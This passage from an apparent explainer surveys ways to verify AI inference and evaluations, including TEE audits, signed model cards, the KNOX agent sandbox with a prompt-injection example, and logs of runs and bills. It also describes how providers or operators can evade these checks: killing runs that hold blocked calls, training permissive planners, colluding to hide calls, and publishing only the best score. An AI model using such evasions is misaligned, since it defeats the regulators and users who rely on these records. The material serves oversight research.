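Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by giving up the guarantee that every step is correct. Their method treats a model as layers of neurons, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. If neuron j receives the values a_i with weights w_ij, its own value is

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

where φ is a fixed function. The server commits to the values of all its neurons. The client picks one neuron in the last layer at random, and the server reveals its value and the values that feed into it. After checking the formula with the correct weights, the client picks one of those earlier neurons and repeats the test, until it reaches the input. In a model with 32 layers of 4,000 neurons, one path would test 32 neurons out of 128,000.

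Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing neurons at random throughout the model. But when two models gave different answers, the differences appeared mostly in the later layers, so a test in an early layer would usually pass. A path always runs from the answer back to the prompt, and the client knows both.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B and the image classifier ResNet-18, the method detected every swap between models that behaved very differently. It also defeated three ways of faking a trace, including one that swapped the scores of possible outputs. These results are encouraging but cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. The protocol's basic guarantee applies to a server that uses a substantially different model, not to one that cleverly changes a single answer. The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge, because the server reveals some of its values.

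The method suits a client who sends many requests and can punish a provider it catches. If a way of cheating had a 5% chance of detection each time, a provider that used it on 100 answers would have a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once. This high overall chance of detection is of little use to a tribunal deciding whether one particular answer is genuine.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers' answers differ, the client repeatedly narrows down the disputed part of the calculation until it can check a small step itself. Halving the disputed part each time would settle a dispute over a billion steps in about 30 rounds.

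### Using a TEE to check an untrusted GPU

Hardware and mathematical checks can also work together. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation and a TEE on the CPU checks it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the GPU, and the provider doesn't need a GPU with a confidential mode.

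Earlier systems of this kind used a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the GPU multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with 4,096 rows, and returns the table C. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way would take about 69 billion individual multiplications. Instead, the TEE picks a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and checks that

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

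The shortcut works less well for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention produces tables that grow with the square of the prompt's length, and in the earlier systems the TEE had to receive them, apply an exponential function to every entry and send them back. In VeriAttn, the GPU also computes the exponentials, and the TEE checks them. The GPU's results contain rounding errors, so Chen and colleagues designed new tests for both the multiplications and the exponentials.

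In tests on Intel TDX with four models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters and a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the first token arrived 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast with VeriAttn as when the TEE did all the work, and 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as with the earlier checking method. The cryptographic system zkLLM took about 100 times as long as VeriAttn.

That speed requires trusting Intel's processor and its signing key again. VeriAttn also does not hide the prompt or the weights from the GPU.

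### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The comparison below uses figures from different models and machines, so it shows overheads only to a rough order of magnitude. For re-execution, it assumes the verifier runs the model over the finished answer in one pass, as Token-DiFR and TOPLOC do.

| | Hardware attestation | Re-execution | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The manufacturer's keys and firmware, the TEE's isolation, and whoever guards the machine | Its own computer and its copy of the model | The hash function, the mathematics, the checking software and the source of the weight commitment |
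| What the verifier must hold | The record, the texts, the expected measurements and the manufacturer's root key | The weights, the exact prompt and answer, and usually the settings or the provider's fingerprints | The weight commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof |
| Cost | 25% to 38% more running time in Jin and colleagues' tests | About 20% to 33% of the cost of generating the answer | 41 to 50 times the cost of inference for *Sable*, 72 to 94 times for FlashProve |
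| Whether it covers sampling | Yes, if the measured program takes its seed from the verifier's nonce | Token-DiFR does, within a tolerance; TOPLOC does not | *Sable* does; DeepProve covers only the highest-scoring token; FlashProve does not; FlashProve-Next tolerates violations in just under half of the tokens |

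## What can evaluators and regulators conclude from attested runs?

A regulator usually wants to know about a model rather than a single answer. If a housing regulator investigates the letting company, it will ask how often the model gives tenants correct advice. The company might reply that the model scored 90% on a test of 500 questions about leases. That claim depends on the model, the questions, the marking and the arithmetic, so an attestation of the score has to cover all four.

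The regulator often can't repeat the test, because the company won't hand over its weights. The regulator can't give the company the questions, because the company could train the model to answer them. A TEE lets each side load its secrets into a program that both have inspected, without showing them to the other.

### How an attestable audit works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit of this kind. An auditor supplies the test data and the code that runs and marks the test, after agreeing on both with a regulator. The provider supplies the model. The machine can belong to someone else, such as a cloud company. The audit works like this:

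1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the provider can first load it into a separate TEE that quantizes it. That TEE signs the hashes of the full and quantized models, which shows that one came from the other.
2. A new TEE starts up for the audit, creates an encryption key and signs a report containing its measurement and the public half of the key. The provider and the auditor check the report, then encrypt the model and the test to that key and upload them.
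3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the uploaded code from interfering with the rest of the TEE. The result is a single score, R.
4. The TEE signs an attestation that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
5. To serve customers, the provider starts another TEE, which downloads the attestation from the log. The provider loads its model, and the TEE stops if the model's hash doesn't match the attestation.
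6. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a new attestation. This covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. The user then checks it against the log.

The last step links one answer to the model's score. If the tenant gets plainly wrong advice, she can show the regulator that a model that scored 90% produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could expose weak audits this way.

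The pseudocode for step 4 passes only the two hashes to the signing function, although the written description includes R. An implementation would have to sign R as well. Otherwise, someone could publish a false score next to a genuine signature.

The tenant can't see the questions, so she has to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen good ones. She also needs to check which version of the model the audit covered, because the design allows a provider to audit the quantized model and serve the full one. The attestation from step 1 links the two models by showing where the quantized one came from, but it doesn't show that they behave alike.

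### Benchmark results and costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on a CPU inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

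| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of inference in the TEE at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The prices in the table support the first figure ($5.80 is 2.2 times $2.61), but 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary CPU's cost to the GPU's. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

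The same 4-bit model's MMLU accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three CPU set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling. They also list a fixed seed of 1337 for every benchmark, so the seed evidently didn't make the answers identical. If all three runs had taken place in TEEs, the provider could have published the highest score with a valid attestation.

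### Signed model cards

Many developers publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model's training data, intended uses and test scores. Readers normally have to take the developer's word for what they contain. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that measures individual properties of a model inside an Intel SGX TEE and signs each result. For accuracy, the signature covers

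h(M), h(D), accuracy

where h(M) is the hash of the model and h(D) is the hash of the test set. Laminator can also sign fairness scores, such as the difference between the rates at which a model turns down men and women, and statements about which data the developer used for training.

The model's hash links these statements. If a bank's record of a loan decision contains the same hash as an accuracy statement and a fairness statement, the applicant knows how the model that made the decision scored on both tests.

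By default, the developer supplies the test set and could choose easy questions without invalidating the signature. Duddu and colleagues therefore let a trusted organisation certify the hash of a standard test set. Without that certificate, a verifier can learn little about the model from a high score on an unknown file.

Laminator's tests used small models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For an evaluation, the system signs the hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test set and the score, and includes the GPU's attestation.

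In PAL\*M, an initiator requests the evaluation, sends a challenge, and later passes the evidence to verifiers. As with any nonce, the challenge proves that the evidence is fresh only to the party that sent it.

Large datasets often stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it, much as Tinfoil does with blocks of model weights. PAL\*M then multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and a prime of 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. The order of the hashes doesn't affect the result, so the program can read records in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position, which reveals whether the owner has swapped two records.

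PAL\*M can sign a statement that one model is a quantized or fine-tuned version of another. If a developer changes a model in either way after its evaluation, a regulator can use the statement to trace the new version back to the evaluated one and ask for a new test.

The signing itself adds little time to an evaluation. Laminator added at most 0.35%, and PAL\*M added between 0.12% and 10.11%, with the highest figure for a test set that stayed on disk. These figures come from *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a presentation by Asokan, who co-authored both systems, and they exclude the overhead of using a TEE.

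### Recording an agent's actions for several regulators

A benchmark score is less informative about an agent that sends emails or handles medical records, because a regulator also needs to know what the agent did. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a sandbox that runs in a TEE and produces evidence that several regulators can check independently.

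Suppose a user asks an agent to find reviews of a product, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. KNOX handles the request in four steps:

1. A planner model reads the user's prompt and writes a manifest. This lists the tool calls it expects in order, the operating system functions the agent may use, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the call with the manifest and allows or blocks it.
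3. The monitor records the call and its verdict in a log and keeps a running hash of the entries, like the one that *EXIA* keeps of a program's inputs.
4. The TEE signs the final value, together with a hash that describes how the work was split between agents. Regulators can recompute both values offline.

A review might contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the user's files to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. That call isn't in the manifest, so the monitor blocks it and the attempt appears in the log.

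The tests ran on Intel TDX and an H100, with simulated versions of 40 services such as Gmail and Slack. They used a pool of 400 test cases, and the check on GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and HIPAA (the US law on health data privacy) used 150 cases. Three open-weight models each served as the executor in turn. The monitor compared tool calls with the manifest without error. It couldn't detect system calls that a tool made while running, so KNOX also relies on the operating system to block those. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and the monitor and operating system together prevented all of them.

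Checking the privacy laws is harder, because KNOX asks another language model to judge whether each disclosure is legal.

| Executor | Illegal disclosures blocked | Legal disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, the log would contain signed approvals for nearly one illegal disclosure in five. A regulator has to assess the judge's accuracy separately, as with a guardrail.

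KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. Duddu and colleagues estimate from earlier benchmarks that the TEE itself adds less than 7%. The low overhead makes it practical to log every action.

The threat model is narrower than a regulator might want. It excludes physical attacks and assumes the planner and executor are standard open-weight models from trusted public sources. In this model, the attacker tries to mislead the agent through the outside content it reads. A developer that tests its own private model on its own server may not fit these assumptions. For example, it could train a planner to write manifests that permit too much, and the monitor would enforce them.

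The log also covers only runs that finish properly. If the program crashes or the operator pauses it, KNOX loses the run and any attestations it had produced. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold. Suppose an agent makes one tool call in each of 100 runs and the monitor blocks 20 of them. If the company kills 15 of the runs with blocked calls before they finish, the regulator sees five blocked calls out of 85, and the rate falls from 20% to about 6%.

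### Choosing which score to publish

An attested score describes one run of one version of a model, and whoever publishes it chooses the run and the version. The letting company could train ten versions, obtain a valid attestation for each and publish only the best score.

Developers have already done something similar without attestation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons.

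The study also submitted several private variants to the real site. Multiple submissions could improve a company's ranking even when the models were identical, because some scores are higher by chance.

The same thing happens with a benchmark of n questions. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard deviation of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that is right half the time on a 500-question test, the standard error of the score is about 2.2 percentage points. If a company tests ten equally good versions whose chance errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.4 points above the true accuracy on average. With 5,000 questions, that gain falls to about 1.1 points. A longer test reduces the benefit of picking a lucky score, but it doesn't stop a company from picking a version that suits the test.

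Attestation makes it harder for a company to publish the score of a specially tuned version of a model and then serve customers a different one, as long as customers compare the model hashes. To limit which scores a company can choose to publish, someone has to fix the test, the seeds and the number of runs beforehand. The designs described so far do this only partly.

| Design | Test | Seed | Number of runs |
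|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The auditor and regulator agree on it beforehand | Fixed in the prototype, but not required by the protocol | No stated limit |
| Laminator | The developer chooses it, and an outside organisation can certify it | Not fixed | No stated limit |
| PAL\*M | The initiator chooses it | Not among the signed values for an evaluation | No stated limit |
| KNOX | The manifest fixes the permitted actions for each prompt, but nothing fixes the set of prompts | Not fixed | No stated limit |

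Attestable Audits offers the best protection of the four because the test is secret and every audit uses a new encryption key. The provider can't repeat the audit unless the auditor uploads the test again, so the auditor can count the attempts. But the attestation doesn't include that count, so a reader of the public log would have to ask the auditor for it. Schnabl and colleagues also leave replay prevention out of their published protocols but note that a real system would need it.

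Keeping the audit questions secret matters because, with a public benchmark such as MMLU, the provider can test as many model versions as it likes on its own machines and submit only the best one. Choosing the questions by a later lottery draw, as Couteau and colleagues propose, would also prevent the provider from practising on the exact test.

### Whether a log contains every run

Readers could account for selective publication if they knew about every run, but a public log shows only the runs that someone entered in it.

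*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for bills. An AI agent's software may send many calls to a broker, which passes them to companies that run models. The user receives an answer and a bill but can't see which calls took place. Suppose the agent made two calls, A and B, at the same price. A dishonest broker could list the receipt for A twice and leave out B. Every receipt would be genuine and the total would be correct, but the bill would misstate which calls took place.

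In the TokenProv system, the user first signs an authorisation, which can limit the number of calls and retries and the total cost. Whenever a call passes from one company to another, both sign a record of the transfer and keep a copy. An auditor then checks that each call a provider accepted has exactly one receipt, and recalculates the bill. If the broker leaves out B, anyone who kept the signed record of B can submit it to show that B is missing.

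In 100 series of attacks with valid signatures, TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler system that only checked individual signed records accepted the first attack in every series. TokenProv had little effect on speed, with average throughput between 94.4% and 107.4% of an unprotected service's.

The auditor did not, however, detect collusion between the companies. In one test, the agent's software and the broker hid a call. In another, those two and the provider presented the same false history. The auditor accepted all 500 attempts in both tests because nobody had submitted evidence that contradicted the colluders' account. Du and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the evidence that reaches the auditor.

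Developers can leave out runs, which is a serious limitation for benchmark scores. A developer that evaluates its own model may control the test software, the servers and the log. If it omits nine runs, no independent company holds a signed record of them.

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose giving an outside service that role for scientific papers. They argue that conferences don't check whether the code described in a paper produced the reported numbers. Some conferences ask volunteers to test an author's code, but working code could still have produced different results from those in the paper.

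The K-Veritas tool runs alongside an experiment, hashes the code, settings and printed results, and records processor and GPU usage. An independent service signs a hash of the whole record with a key that the author never holds. The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final report shows how many runs took place and how many the author kept. In one public record, an author trained a small language model for 2 hours and 23 minutes. The report lists one run, no failures and a seed of 1337.

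K-Veritas counts only the runs that authors make through it. If a report listed ten runs and one published score, readers would have reason to treat the score with caution. But an author could try ten seeds without the tool, then repeat the best one with it, and the report would list only one run. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool does not cover runs made outside it, and suggest that authors also register their plans in advance.

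K-Veritas doesn't use a TEE, so someone who controls the operating system can feed it false information. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation, which would make the recorded runs harder to fake but wouldn't reveal runs on another machine.

Short evaluations are also hard to verify from hardware activity. One published record covers a 1.8-second run, which produced too little data to judge whether the activity matched the claimed computation, according to its report. The registry held only 43 records in October 2026. Keita and Homan want conferences to start with voluntary reports and estimate that making them compulsory would take three to eight years.

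Under a stricter standard for logs of AI agents, a log is complete only if no action can take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to record its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. K-Veritas meets this standard by intercepting the agent's tool calls, much as KNOX's monitor does. This guarantees that the log contains every covered action within a session, but not that a regulator sees every session.
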